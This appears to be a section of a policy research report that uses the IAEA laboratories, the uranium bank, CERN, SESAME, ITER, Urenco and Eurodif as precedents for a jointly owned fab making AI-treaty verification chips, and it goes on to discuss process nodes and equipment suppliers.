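A fab that belongs to a company or a state is subject to its host country's courts and emergency powers, but an international organization can negotiate an exemption from both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has run laboratories at Seibersdorf, Austria, on those terms for decades. The United States, China and Russia all take part in the laboratories' work. Because the laboratories only test samples, they are a better model for inspecting treaty chips than for making them.

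### From a dusty surface to a report

Two laboratories at Seibersdorf work on safeguards, the agency's term for these checks. The Nuclear Material Laboratory measures uranium and plutonium that a country has declared, to see whether its accounts are right. The Environmental Sample Laboratory looks for traces of undeclared material.

The second kind of test began in Iraq in the 1990s, when inspectors could not take ordinary samples from a bombed nuclear site. They instead wiped the debris with cotton towels and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched, according to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*. In January 1996 the agency began taking wipe samples to record which traces were normal at each plant, and in 1998 it made them part of routine inspections.

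Suppose an inspector visits a plant whose operator says it enriches uranium only to the low level that power stations need. The inspector opens a sealed kit. According to Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski's *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, the kit normally holds seven cotton cloths and two pairs of gloves. After wiping a surface, the inspector seals each cloth in its own bag and puts the bags inside a larger one. Someone then carries the sample to Seibersdorf or sends it there by secure transport.

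Staff at Seibersdorf screen each cloth sample for radioactivity and replace the name of the country and site with a code. They may analyse the sample themselves or send it to a laboratory elsewhere. IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* describes two methods. Particle analysis examines single specks of uranium or plutonium and can show how enriched each one is. Bulk analysis measures the average content of the whole cloth. The agency always uses particle analysis and often has a separate laboratory do bulk analysis at the same time. Both methods can detect less than a trillionth of a gram.

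The results go into a secure database. According to Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample*, analysts who know where the sample came from compare the results with the country's declaration, and a group of inspectors and other specialists then weighs them against everything else the agency knows about that country. The group's findings go into an annual report on safeguards.

### Twenty-six other laboratories

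Seibersdorf can handle at most a fifth of the IAEA's environmental samples, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). The rest go to a network that had 26 laboratories in mid-2025. The European Commission and 13 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, take part in the network, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

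The code makes cheating harder, because an analyst who wanted to protect an ally would not know which result to falsify. It also limits what governments can learn. American laboratories report their findings to a national branch of the network, according to *Bulk Analysis of International Atomic Energy Agency Environmental Samples*. Without the code, officials in Washington might therefore learn of another country's plant before the agency had evaluated the result. The agency also mixes in test samples whose contents it already knows, and a careless or dishonest laboratory can't tell these from real ones.

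These precautions have gaps. An expert might recognise which plant a sample came from if its mixture of isotopes is unusual. Nearly all the samples of declared material stay at Seibersdorf, without the protection of a second laboratory. The agency itself holds the key to the codes and decides what the results mean.

An accused country can still use the measurements to defend itself. In 2003, swipe samples from Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz contained highly enriched uranium, and Iran blamed contaminated centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. Two years later, the IAEA compared the particles with parts obtained from Pakistan and concluded that the evidence largely supported Iran's explanation.

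Using many laboratories takes time. The number of environmental samples has doubled in a decade to about 600 a year, and by 2024 the average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019. Balsley and colleagues say a new laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify.

### Who pays for the instruments

The laboratories started in 1959 in the basement of a former Vienna hotel that was then the agency's headquarters. In 1962 they moved to land beside Austria's nuclear research centre. By the late 1980s they employed 169 people of about 40 nationalities, according to an IAEA bulletin. But most of the site's laboratories work on subjects such as farming and health.

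Compulsory contributions from member states fund the agency's regular budget of more than €400 million a year. The United States pays about a quarter of it, and over a third goes to safeguards. But much of the money for new buildings and instruments is voluntary. Between 2009 and 2015 the agency replaced its 1970s safeguards laboratory and extended the one for environmental samples, its largest capital project up to then. The work cost €77.16 million, of which 18 member states donated €56.08 million (73%), according to the IAEA. A separate programme renovated the other laboratories. Donors gave more than €32 million for its first phase, and 52 countries helped to pay for the last phase, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes modernisation of its laboratories* reports.

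Germany paid for one of the laboratories' mass spectrometers, which sort atoms by mass. It went into service in 2012. The large spectrometer that the agency uses to examine single particles came from Cameca, a French company with an American owner. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the IAEA says that improvements increasingly depend on voluntary support, and it lists the timely replacement of critical instruments among its most urgent needs. A government could therefore weaken the laboratories without breaking any promise, by giving nothing when the instruments wear out.

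Governments can also stop cooperating altogether. In September 1982 the United States suspended its participation in the agency for several months after other members rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. A treaty chip organization would need a reserve large enough to keep operating if either power stopped participating.

### What the agreement with Austria protects

The agency's host agreement with Austria, signed in December 1957, makes the agency's headquarters inviolable, so Austrian police and officials may enter only with the director general's consent. The two sides can extend this protection to other sites, such as laboratories. Austria may not search, requisition or expropriate the agency's property, and its courts cannot hear a case against the agency unless the agency waives its immunity. If Austria and the agency disagree about the agreement, three arbitrators decide.

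This is much stronger protection than a company has. If Nexperia had been an international organization with an agreement like this one, neither the Dutch minister nor the Enterprise Chamber could lawfully have taken control of it. But the host's police would also need the organization's permission to enter a fab, even to catch an employee who was altering chips.

A site with immunity also needs guards. The modernisation project gave the Seibersdorf laboratories a new security enclosure and main gate so that the site could have independent security control, according to *Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services* (Kuno, Claude and colleagues, 2016).

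Austria promises to give the agency the same priority for services such as electricity and water as its own essential agencies. The promise doesn't cover laboratory equipment, and nothing in the agreement obliges Austria or any other country to sell the agency a mass spectrometer or send an engineer to repair one. A wider 1959 agreement on the agency's immunities exempts goods for its official use from import and export bans, but it binds only the states that have accepted it and doesn't oblige any company to sell. The same immunities would protect a fab from its host country, but they wouldn't stop BIS or China's commerce ministry from cutting off its supplies.

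### Accusations of bias

An organization with broad immunities and a multinational staff can still seem to favour one side. In October 2009 an American diplomat reported in a cable that the IAEA's incoming director general, Yukiya Amano, was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision". WikiLeaks published the cable a year later, and critics of the agency have cited it since.

Iran's accusations in 2025 were more serious. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext and of passing confidential information to Israel. In early July, acting under a new law, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

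The director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon and that the decision to attack was political. The agency also told Iran that the safeguards agreement could not be suspended under any circumstances (IAEA, 2026).

In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume inspections, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged. In March 2026 the IAEA (2026) said Iran was still allowing access to undamaged sites but had not provided all the reports and access that its safeguards agreement required after the attacks.

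Coding the samples could not have prevented this dispute, because Iran mainly complained about who saw its information and how other governments used the agency's conclusions. A chip-testing laboratory would face the same suspicion if it knew which data centre each chip came from, since that could help an attacker choose targets. The laboratory should hold as little of this information as possible and keep it from its analysts.

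### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The agency also owns a uranium reserve that countries may need to rely on. It keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill the core of a large power reactor, at a metals plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. A member state can buy from the reserve if political or other exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply, it cannot get fuel on the market, and it is complying with its safeguards agreement.

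Donors gave about $150 million, enough to buy the uranium and run the bank for 20 years:

| Donor | Approximate contribution |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by Warren Buffett | $50 million |
| United States | $49 million |
| European Union | €25 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Kuwait | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |
| Kazakhstan | $400,000, plus the site and other help |

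Raising all the money in advance prevents any donor from closing the bank by missing a yearly payment. Two governments setting up a treaty chip organization could fund it the same way.

Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015. The agency owns and controls the uranium, while the plant's Kazakh operator stores and guards it. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the agency also made transit agreements with Russia in 2015 and China in 2017. The first uranium arrived from France through Russia in October 2019.

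The first delivery came nearly nine years after the board's approval, even though the agency was buying an ordinary product and storing it at an existing plant. A reserve of treaty chips would be easier to move. A million packaged chips might weigh a few hundred kilograms, so a single cargo plane could carry them, though the agreement should still guarantee the right to fly over countries along the route.

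Uranium is easier to keep in reserve than treaty chips, however. It remains usable for decades, and fuel from one supplier can replace fuel from another, while treaty chips could become useless if someone found a flaw in their design. The bank also protects against an interruption in one country's supply, and the agency can refill it by buying from several producers. If a single fab made all the treaty chips and then stopped, a reserve would only delay the shortage.

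### A laboratory that only tests chips

Several features of Seibersdorf would suit a chip-testing laboratory. The laboratory could have the same immunities and a multinational staff. It could also lead a network of American, Chinese and third-country laboratories, and remove the labels that show where each chip came from.

Test samples would be especially useful. Someone could make a few chips with known alterations and mix them with the genuine ones. The share each laboratory found would be its measured detection rate, which both governments would need to decide how many chips to sample. They would have to account for every altered chip so that none ended up in a data centre.

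Measurements of chips would be harder to repeat than those at Seibersdorf because imaging destroys the chip. A second laboratory could still photograph each exposed layer before anyone removed it, which would reveal a careless or dishonest laboratory but not a change that doesn't show up in pictures. Uranium measurements don't have this last problem, because an attacker cannot make highly enriched uranium give the same mass spectrometer reading as low-enriched uranium.

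A fab has a further problem, which is that the people who depend on it need its product as well as its honesty.

| | Chip-testing laboratory | Fab |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take over the work? | Other laboratories in the network | Only another fab that has already adapted and tested the design |
| What happens after a month's stoppage? | Results arrive late | Deliveries stop if there is no reserve |
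| Who makes the main equipment? | Companies in the United States, Europe, Japan and China | Few suppliers, with American ones hard to avoid |
| What does immunity from the host protect? | Samples, records and staff | The site and staff, but not foreign supplies |

A laboratory would be much easier to build than a fab. An electron microscope suitable for this work costs very roughly $1 million, and the whole Seibersdorf safeguards project cost about 1% as much as VSMC's new fab in Singapore. A treaty fab could be far smaller than VSMC's, but it would still need dozens of kinds of machine, whereas a laboratory could start with a few microscopes and equipment for removing a chip's layers.

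The IAEA could not take on the work under its current statute, which limits it to atomic energy. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Such an agency could own the laboratory. But Belfield expects its first members to be allies, and China might never see a laboratory it joined later as neutral.

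Starting small has worked in nuclear verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker also points out that the IAEA's earlier inspections repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites because they concentrated on declared ones. A chip laboratory would have the same limitation, since it could examine only the chips that inspectors brought in. But it could start before the two powers had chosen a factory, by testing security chips already on sale.

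## What do CERN, ITER and shared enrichment plants show about joint ownership?

The laboratories at Seibersdorf only test samples, whereas two rivals that owned a treaty chip fab together would have to pay for the factory, equip it and keep it running through their disputes. Governments have shared a few large machines and plants in this way. CERN, near Geneva, and SESAME, in Jordan, run particle accelerators for research. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. Urenco and Eurodif are European companies set up to enrich uranium.

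| Project | Founding agreement | Members | Voting | Who supplies the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Convention of 1953 | 25 states, nearly all European | One vote each, usually by simple majority | CERN buys most of it with members' money |
| SESAME | Statutes modelled on CERN's, 2004 | Mostly Middle Eastern, including Israel and Iran | One vote each | Donors, and purchases with members' money |
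| ITER | Agreement of 2006 | US, China, Russia, EU, Japan, India, South Korea | Unanimous on major matters, otherwise weighted by contribution | Mostly companies in each member's territory |
| Urenco | Treaty of Almelo, 1970 | Britain, Germany, Netherlands | Unanimous among the three governments | A centrifuge maker it now shares with France |
| Eurodif | French company, 1973 | France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Iran | Under French company law | France |

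### CERN and its Russian partners

Twelve European states founded CERN to build accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out work for military purposes and requires the organization to publish its results or make them generally available. Members pay according to their national income. They may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security.

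CERN could work with Soviet scientists during the Cold War because it had few secrets to protect. In 1967 it agreed to supply equipment for a new Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, which was about to become the most powerful in the world. In return, physicists from CERN's member states could run experiments there. The Soviet Union did not have to join CERN to make this exchange.

Russia never became a member either. It worked with CERN under a five-year agreement that renewed automatically unless one side gave notice. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status (World Nuclear News, *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*). Russia had no vote when the member states decided on 15 December 2023 to let the agreement expire on 30 November 2024 (CERN (2023)).

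About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before Russia invaded Ukraine (Physics Today, *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*). CERN told those still taking part that any individual agreement that ran past the end date would stop automatically (Meduza, *Concerning CERN*, 2024). A CERN spokesperson estimated that around 90 Russians had moved to laboratories elsewhere and could continue their work (The Moscow Times, 2024).

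The Council made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, an international organization with 16 member countries and its own agreement with CERN. The Council decided not to end that agreement, though restrictions from March 2022 remain in place, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. Scientists at JINR could therefore stay when colleagues from Russian national institutes had to leave.

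The main lesson for a treaty chip fab is that an outside partner has little protection. If China joined a mostly Western organization under a renewable agreement, the members could end its participation without its consent. Full membership would be safer, but not safe enough under CERN's rules, because two thirds of the members can expel a state for failing to meet its obligations. The exception for JINR suggests that belonging to an international organization can help, even when it is based in a country under sanctions.

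### SESAME: hostile members and blocked payments

SESAME's members have been much more hostile to each other than CERN's. When SESAME opened near Amman in 2017, its members were Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. Iran and Pakistan do not recognise Israel, and Turkey does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus. Scientists from these places use its bright X-rays to study materials, proteins and archaeological objects.

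SESAME began with an old German accelerator that its owners would otherwise have scrapped. Staff used parts of it to feed a new main ring, and CERN supplied magnets for the ring with €5 million from the European Union. This outside help left SESAME's members with less to agree on and pay for themselves.

SESAME survived severe disputes between its members. In 2010 attackers in Tehran killed two Iranian physicists, Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, who had both represented Iran at SESAME. Iran blamed Israel, but both countries stayed in the organization and were still members when they went to war in June 2025.

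Funding was harder to protect. In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each promised $5 million towards construction, but banking sanctions then prevented Iran from paying much of its share because it couldn't find a bank that would transfer the money. A treaty chip organization could have the same problem if American sanctions covered a Chinese bank or agency that handled its contributions, so it would need a payment route that both governments had exempted from sanctions in advance.

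SESAME shows that enemies can share a scientific instrument for years. But a member that lost access to it would miss only some experiments, which matters far less than losing a supply of treaty chips.

### ITER: paying with parts

ITER is the closest precedent for joint American and Chinese membership, since both countries have equal standing in it. It is a reactor that will release energy by fusing atomic nuclei. Its seven members signed an agreement in November 2006 that gives it an initial life of 35 years (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006*).

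The EU covers about 46% of ITER's construction cost and each of the other members about 9%. Members contribute most of their share as parts instead of money. India, for example, agreed to supply the cryostat, the steel vacuum chamber that encloses the reactor. India's national agency for ITER ordered it from an Indian company, which sent the sections to France. The members had fixed the value of each part beforehand, so India would receive the same credit however much the cryostat cost.

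In-kind contributions let governments spend their money at home and give their companies experience of building a reactor. They also helped settle a dispute over where to build ITER. Japan had wanted to host it, and after Japan gave way to France, the EU transferred some of its own work to Japanese suppliers. That work was worth about 10% of the construction cost, according to the European Commission. The EU also promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general. Two governments arguing over the site of a treaty chip fab could make a similar trade.

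ITER's members share what they learn. If a company invents something while working on the project, its government must give the other members a free licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. Those members can also get a licence for commercial fusion on non-discriminatory terms. Older trade secrets have more protection. ITER may use them to build and repair the reactor, but the owner can sell the other members a finished part instead of revealing how it was made. The companies that make chipmaking machines would probably insist on at least that much protection.

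The ITER agreement does not require members to transfer equipment or technology if their own export control laws forbid it. This has been tolerable for a fusion experiment, but the same clause would undermine a treaty chip fab, because the United States could withhold a spare part, or China a rare earth, without breaking the fab's agreement.

#### The American exit and Russia's continued membership

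The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and what is now the EU began designing ITER together in 1988. The US Congress cut off funding a decade later, and the United States withdrew. The remaining partners redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much. The United States returned in 2003, the year China and South Korea joined.

The 2006 ITER agreement makes leaving harder. No member could give notice during the first ten years after it took effect in 2007, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. The host, the EU, cannot leave at all. Even so, Congress gave ITER about $11 million for 2008 instead of the $160 million the administration had requested. The United States remained a member, and ITER could do little except wait for the money.

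Russia remained a member of ITER after invading Ukraine and kept sending parts, including a large ring-shaped magnet that reached France in early 2023. Unlike the CERN convention, the ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. The other members also needed the Russian parts. A partner that supplies an essential part is hard to exclude, but it could also stop the project by withholding that part.

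#### Why ITER is late

In 2006 ITER's members expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to produce its first plasma in 2016. Under the plan ITER presented in July 2024, research will start in 2034, and the reactor will first use its full fusion fuel in 2039. The plan added about €5 billion to a cost that was already around €20 billion. The exact total is unknown because members do not have to report what their parts actually cost. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated the total at $65 billion, about three times ITER's figure at the time.

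Shared manufacture caused part of ITER's delay. A design change could affect parts on order in several countries, and the director-general couldn't simply instruct the national agencies to make the change or pay for it. An outside review in 2013 urged the central organization and the agencies to align their interests. From 2015, a new director-general, Bernard Bigot, had a reserve fund to pay for changes and a board that brought the agencies into decisions.

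The vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped chamber that will hold the plasma, had the same difficulty. South Korea is making four of its nine sections and Europe five. The edges of the first Korean sections were slightly out of shape, so workers could not weld them together as planned. A single manufacturer could have made the same mistake, but it might have found the problem before shipping the sections to another continent. Cracks in cooling pipes, a more ordinary manufacturing fault, caused another long repair.

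Other delays came from building a machine nobody had built before. The design was unfinished when the members divided up the work, and physicists later asked for extra magnets to control the plasma. In 2023 ITER decided to line the reactor with tungsten instead of beryllium, which required more heating equipment and more tests. Nobody can say exactly how many years each cause added, because an unfinished design causes far longer delays when seven agencies are already buying parts for it.

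A treaty chip fab on a mature node would avoid most delays from unproven technology, since other factories already run the process. It could avoid much of the delay from members' equipment contributions by collecting money and buying standard machines. If members supplied equipment instead, the fab couldn't open until all of them had delivered, and a missing etching machine could delay it just as a missing vessel section delays ITER.

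### Urenco's sealed centrifuges

CERN and ITER publish their results, and neither makes a security device that members rely on against each other. Enrichment plants are closer to a treaty chip fab because they make an essential product with secret technology. Most power reactors need uranium with a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed, which separates the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier atoms. A plant runs thousands of them in sequence, and the same machines can make material for a bomb.

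Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together in the Treaty of Almelo, which is reproduced in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). The three governments sit on a Joint Committee, which must decide unanimously on exports, secrecy, technology transfers and where to build major installations. The committee can give the enrichment company Urenco binding instructions on these matters, but Urenco says the committee has no role in day-to-day operations. A treaty chip fab could divide authority the same way, so that officials would not have to approve routine purchases.

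The treaty also requires Urenco to try to meet all orders from customers in the three countries, even if it has to build more capacity. If money is the obstacle, a government can insist on an order by paying whatever part of the extra cost the other governments won't cover. After ten years a member may leave with a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy and peaceful use continue until the parties agree on replacements.

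The partners still had serious disagreements. They had planned to develop a single centrifuge, but each had already spent heavily on its own design, and in 1974 they decided to continue separately. They also dropped the rule that each would pay an equal share of every plant. At one stage each country owned 90% of the plants on its territory, according to a 2005 expert report for the IAEA. They later returned to joint ownership. In the late 1970s, Dutch concerns about nuclear weapons held up a plan to supply Brazil. These partners were allies, and American and Chinese officials would probably find it much harder to agree unanimously.

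#### What the casing hides

Urenco now gets its centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which it owns jointly with the French nuclear company Orano (formerly Areva). Both owners use ETC's centrifuges but compete to sell enriched uranium. France joined the arrangement through a treaty printed in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). Under that treaty, owning shares in ETC does not give anyone access to its classified information, and both companies are entitled to as many centrifuges as they certify they need.

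ETC also supplies sealed centrifuges, often called black boxes, to plants outside the three original countries. Its own staff assemble them at the plant. The customer connects them to pipes and power and runs the plant without learning how to make a centrifuge. This works partly because the centrifuges need no maintenance inside the casing.

Glaser (2009) explains in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* that a centrifuge's casing hides the rotor, the bearings and other sensitive parts from such a customer. But by operating the machines, the customer can work out how fast the rotor spins and how well each machine separates uranium, and will gradually learn how to arrange and run thousands of them. Even someone who saw inside would not learn the manufacturing methods and fine tolerances that make a good centrifuge reliable.

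Urenco's plant in New Mexico uses sealed centrifuges. Urenco says a 1992 treaty with Washington allowed classified information about the plant to enter the United States, so Nephew and Clawson (2025) slightly overstate the case when they write in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* that Americans have no access to the plant's technology. Russia has supplied China with enrichment plants on a similar basis since the 1990s. Glaser points out that all these customers already had nuclear weapons and the suppliers trusted them, so the arrangement had not been tested between rivals.

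Sealing the machines would work less well in a fab. Engineers often have to open chipmaking machines to clean them and replace worn parts, and the fab's staff must adjust the settings to keep the process stable. The machines' makers could send their own engineers to do the most sensitive work, but that would make the fab even more dependent on those companies.

Sealed machines in a chip factory would also worry inspectors. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium without opening a centrifuge, but pictures of sampled chips would not reveal every change a sealed machine might have made. Machine makers could therefore keep the inside of a pump secret more easily than the settings of a machine that implants atoms in transistors.

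Sealing cannot protect designs held elsewhere. In 1974 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan gained access to classified centrifuge designs in the Netherlands. He worked for a laboratory that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Pakistan used what he took in its bomb programme, and he later passed centrifuge designs to Iran and Libya. A treaty chip fab would have to apply its security rules to contractors as strictly as to its own staff.

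### Eurodif: a share without fuel

Eurodif built one large enrichment plant in France, using an older technology that only France controlled. Its foreign partners helped pay for the plant and expected enriched uranium in return. Iran bought Sweden's 10% share in the mid-1970s. It also lent $1 billion for construction in exchange for the right to buy 10% of the output, and in 1977 it paid another $180 million towards future deliveries, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

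The plant opened in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. The new government had little interest in nuclear power and cancelled the contract. It then demanded its loan back, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. By the time they settled in 1991, Iran wanted the uranium after all. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran got back $1.6 billion, including interest, but never received any fuel.

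Iran kept an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, through its 40% share of a company called Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif. But according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 1991 settlement gave Iran no right to enriched uranium and no access to technology. Iranian officials have since used the case to argue that Iran must enrich its own uranium, and they blame American pressure on France. Their account leaves out Iran's own cancellation, but the cancellation doesn't explain away the later refusal. Iran still owned part of the plant when it asked for fuel, and its stake did not help it get any.

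Italy had the opposite problem. According to the IAEA's expert report, it had to take and pay for its share of the output even after its nuclear programme fell behind, and it tried to change the terms. A treaty chip fab should let members reduce their orders if they build fewer data centres than expected.

Russia later offered another kind of partnership at Angarsk, in Siberia. A Russian state company would keep at least 51% of an international enrichment centre there, and foreign companies could own the rest. Glaser notes that the Russian company could make all the strategic decisions without its partners. The centre did not own the enrichment plant, which belonged to another Russian state company. This arrangement protected Russia's technology completely, but it left the foreign owners dependent on a supply contract and the Russian government's guarantee.

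If China owned part of a treaty chip fab in a country politically close to the United States, it could end up like Iran, with shares and dividends but no chips. China's right to deliveries would have to come from a treaty that bound the host country, and that right should last at least as long as the AI agreement required the chips.

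## What process, machines and staff would an internationally owned fab need?

Two rivals that wanted to share a fab would first have to decide what its chips should do, because that determines the process node and most of the cost. A chip that only stores a key and signs records could be made on a small production line using technology from about 2001. A guarantee processor that checks an AI chip's calculations would need a process of about 28 nm and far more expensive machines.

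### From the chip's job to the process node

OpenTitan is a good model for a signing chip. It is an open-source design that Google and several other organizations develop through the British non-profit lowRISC. The first production version runs at 100 MHz (OpenTitan datasheet), roughly the speed of a home computer's processor in the mid-1990s. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that outsiders can verify the design. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton supplies the chips to Google but does not sell them on the open market. lowRISC offers to adapt the design to other nodes and foundries, so a neutral fab could start from it.

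The same circuit takes up more room on an older node. Ciani, Parisi and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential*, fitted an extended version of OpenTitan into 1.7 mm² on GlobalFoundries' 22 nm process. If area grew with the square of the node number, which is only a rough guide, that circuit would cover about 15 mm² at 65 nm and 59 mm² at 130 nm. A 130 nm signing chip measuring 2 by 2 mm would therefore need a much simpler design, closer to that of an old bank-card chip.

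The chip also has to retain its key when the power is off. OpenTitan's first version has flash memory on the chip, but foundries rarely offer built-in flash on nodes smaller than 28 nm. According to OpenTitan, the next version replaces flash with resistive memory so that the design will suit newer processes. Resistive memory stores data by changing a material's electrical resistance. The fab would need a process that includes one of these memories, and not every 28 nm process does.

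A guarantee processor would have to do much more computation. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing blocks they count in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. Nvidia's B200 performs roughly 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1/192 of that is about 23 trillion. Google's first AI chip, in use from 2015, was made on a 28 nm process and performed 92 trillion operations a second. A 28 nm treaty chip could therefore do the job with about a quarter of that chip's circuits, or more if it had to handle the more precise numbers common in training.

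Moving the data may be harder than checking it. Links between AI chips often exceed 400 gigabits a second, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and Petrie and Aarne point to network cards that handle 800. Chips split this traffic across parallel lanes. A 28 nm chip can manage about 25 gigabits a second per lane, and in 2014 Broadcom introduced a 28 nm network switch with 128 such lanes. But the newest network cards use lanes that carry 100 gigabits a second or more. A 28 nm guarantee processor would need converter chips to connect to them. These would have to come from a newer fab elsewhere, and both powers would have to trust them too.

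| Process node | What the treaty chip could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | Store a key and sign records | About 3 gigabits a second per lane |
| 65 nm | Also fingerprint the traffic on a slower network link | About 10 gigabits a second per lane |
| 28 nm | Recheck a small share of an AI chip's work | Needs converters for the fastest links |
| 22 nm | The same, using less power | Some versions need special wafers, mainly from the French company Soitec |

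Some monitoring might not need a special chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device for the 100-gigabit links between a data centre and the outside world. It would use FPGAs, which are commercial chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Optical splitters would let each government check what the other's processors were sending. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

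This device has a narrower function than a guarantee processor because it monitors only what enters and leaves the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, the owner of 200,000 GPUs could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days by hiding data in a model's answers. Preventing this would require more exact ways of rerunning the model to check its answers. Governments could still install such devices while a fab was under construction.

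### The machines and who makes them

A mature-node line needs about a dozen main types of machine. The table lists leading suppliers, though some cover only part of a step.

| Step | American | Japanese or European | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | None for mass production | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE |
| Coating and developing the light-sensitive film | None of any size | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Kingsemi |
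| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron, Hitachi High-Tech | AMEC, Naura |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | Tokyo Electron, ASM International, Ulvac | Naura, Piotech |
| Heating in furnaces | Applied Materials | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric | Naura |
| Implanting atoms | Applied Materials, Axcelis | Sumitomo Heavy Industries, Nissin | Kingstone |
| Polishing | Applied Materials | Ebara | Hwatsing |
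| Cleaning | Lam Research | Screen, Tokyo Electron | ACM Research's Shanghai company, Naura |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Onto | Hitachi High-Tech | Skyverse |
| Testing finished wafers | Teradyne | Advantest | Changchuan |
| Writing masks | Applied Materials, for simpler masks | NuFlare, JEOL, IMS, Mycronic | None established |

Equipping a fab without any American machines would be hard, though possible in theory. KLA's machines for finding defects have few good substitutes, and many Japanese and European machines contain American parts. The fab could buy masks from a specialist instead of making its own, but inspectors would then have to watch a second company for altered masks.

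Lithography is the step that depends most on the node. A 130 nm line can print its finest layers with fairly old ultraviolet machines, many of which are still running. At 28 nm, the finest layers need immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A new one costs about €75 million, and only ASML and Nikon have sold them in volume. In 2025 SMIC, China's largest foundry, was still testing a Chinese-made immersion machine.

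Older machines are also available second-hand, especially for 200 mm wafers, the size that many fabs at 90 nm and above still use. Dealers buy them from fabs that are closing or upgrading, then overhaul and resell them. Buying used gets around a maker's refusal to sell, but the buyer often still needs the maker for software and spare parts. Supply can also shrink for political reasons. By early 2024 Samsung and SK Hynix were storing old machines instead of selling them, partly because they feared breaching American export controls. Inspectors would want to replace or thoroughly check a used machine's control computer, since they wouldn't know who had worked on it.

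### Would a mixed line be harder to stop?

Buying machines from both the United States and China makes a fab harder to shut down only if each machine has a substitute from the other side. If the fab etched only with American machines and cleaned wafers only with Chinese ones, either government could halt production by withdrawing parts and engineers, because every wafer needs both steps. That fab would be easier to stop than one that bought everything from a single side.

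If the fab had an American and a Chinese machine for every step, losing either would only slow it down. But it would have to buy more machines than it needed. It would also have to develop two sets of settings, because an etching recipe that works on a Lam machine will not work unchanged on one from AMEC. Engineers would have to use both machines regularly to keep the backup ready, and inspectors would have to understand twice as many types of machine.

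Finding a second supplier of machines for most steps looks feasible at 130 nm, where Chinese machines have been in commercial use for years. At 28 nm, the fab would still depend on Dutch or Japanese lithography machines. Either line should probably be based on Japanese and European machines, with Chinese ones as a second source for steps such as etching and cleaning. The main weakness would then be the fab's dependence on American inspection machines, so it could keep a spare of each.

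Chinese negotiators might prefer that each side be able to stop the production line, as each could with paired chips, but that would add another way for the fab to fail. The choice of supplier matters most for the machines that implant atoms in transistors, because ordinary imaging would miss an alteration made at that step. Each power would probably feel safer with a Japanese machine there than with one from the other power.

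### Materials that have to keep arriving

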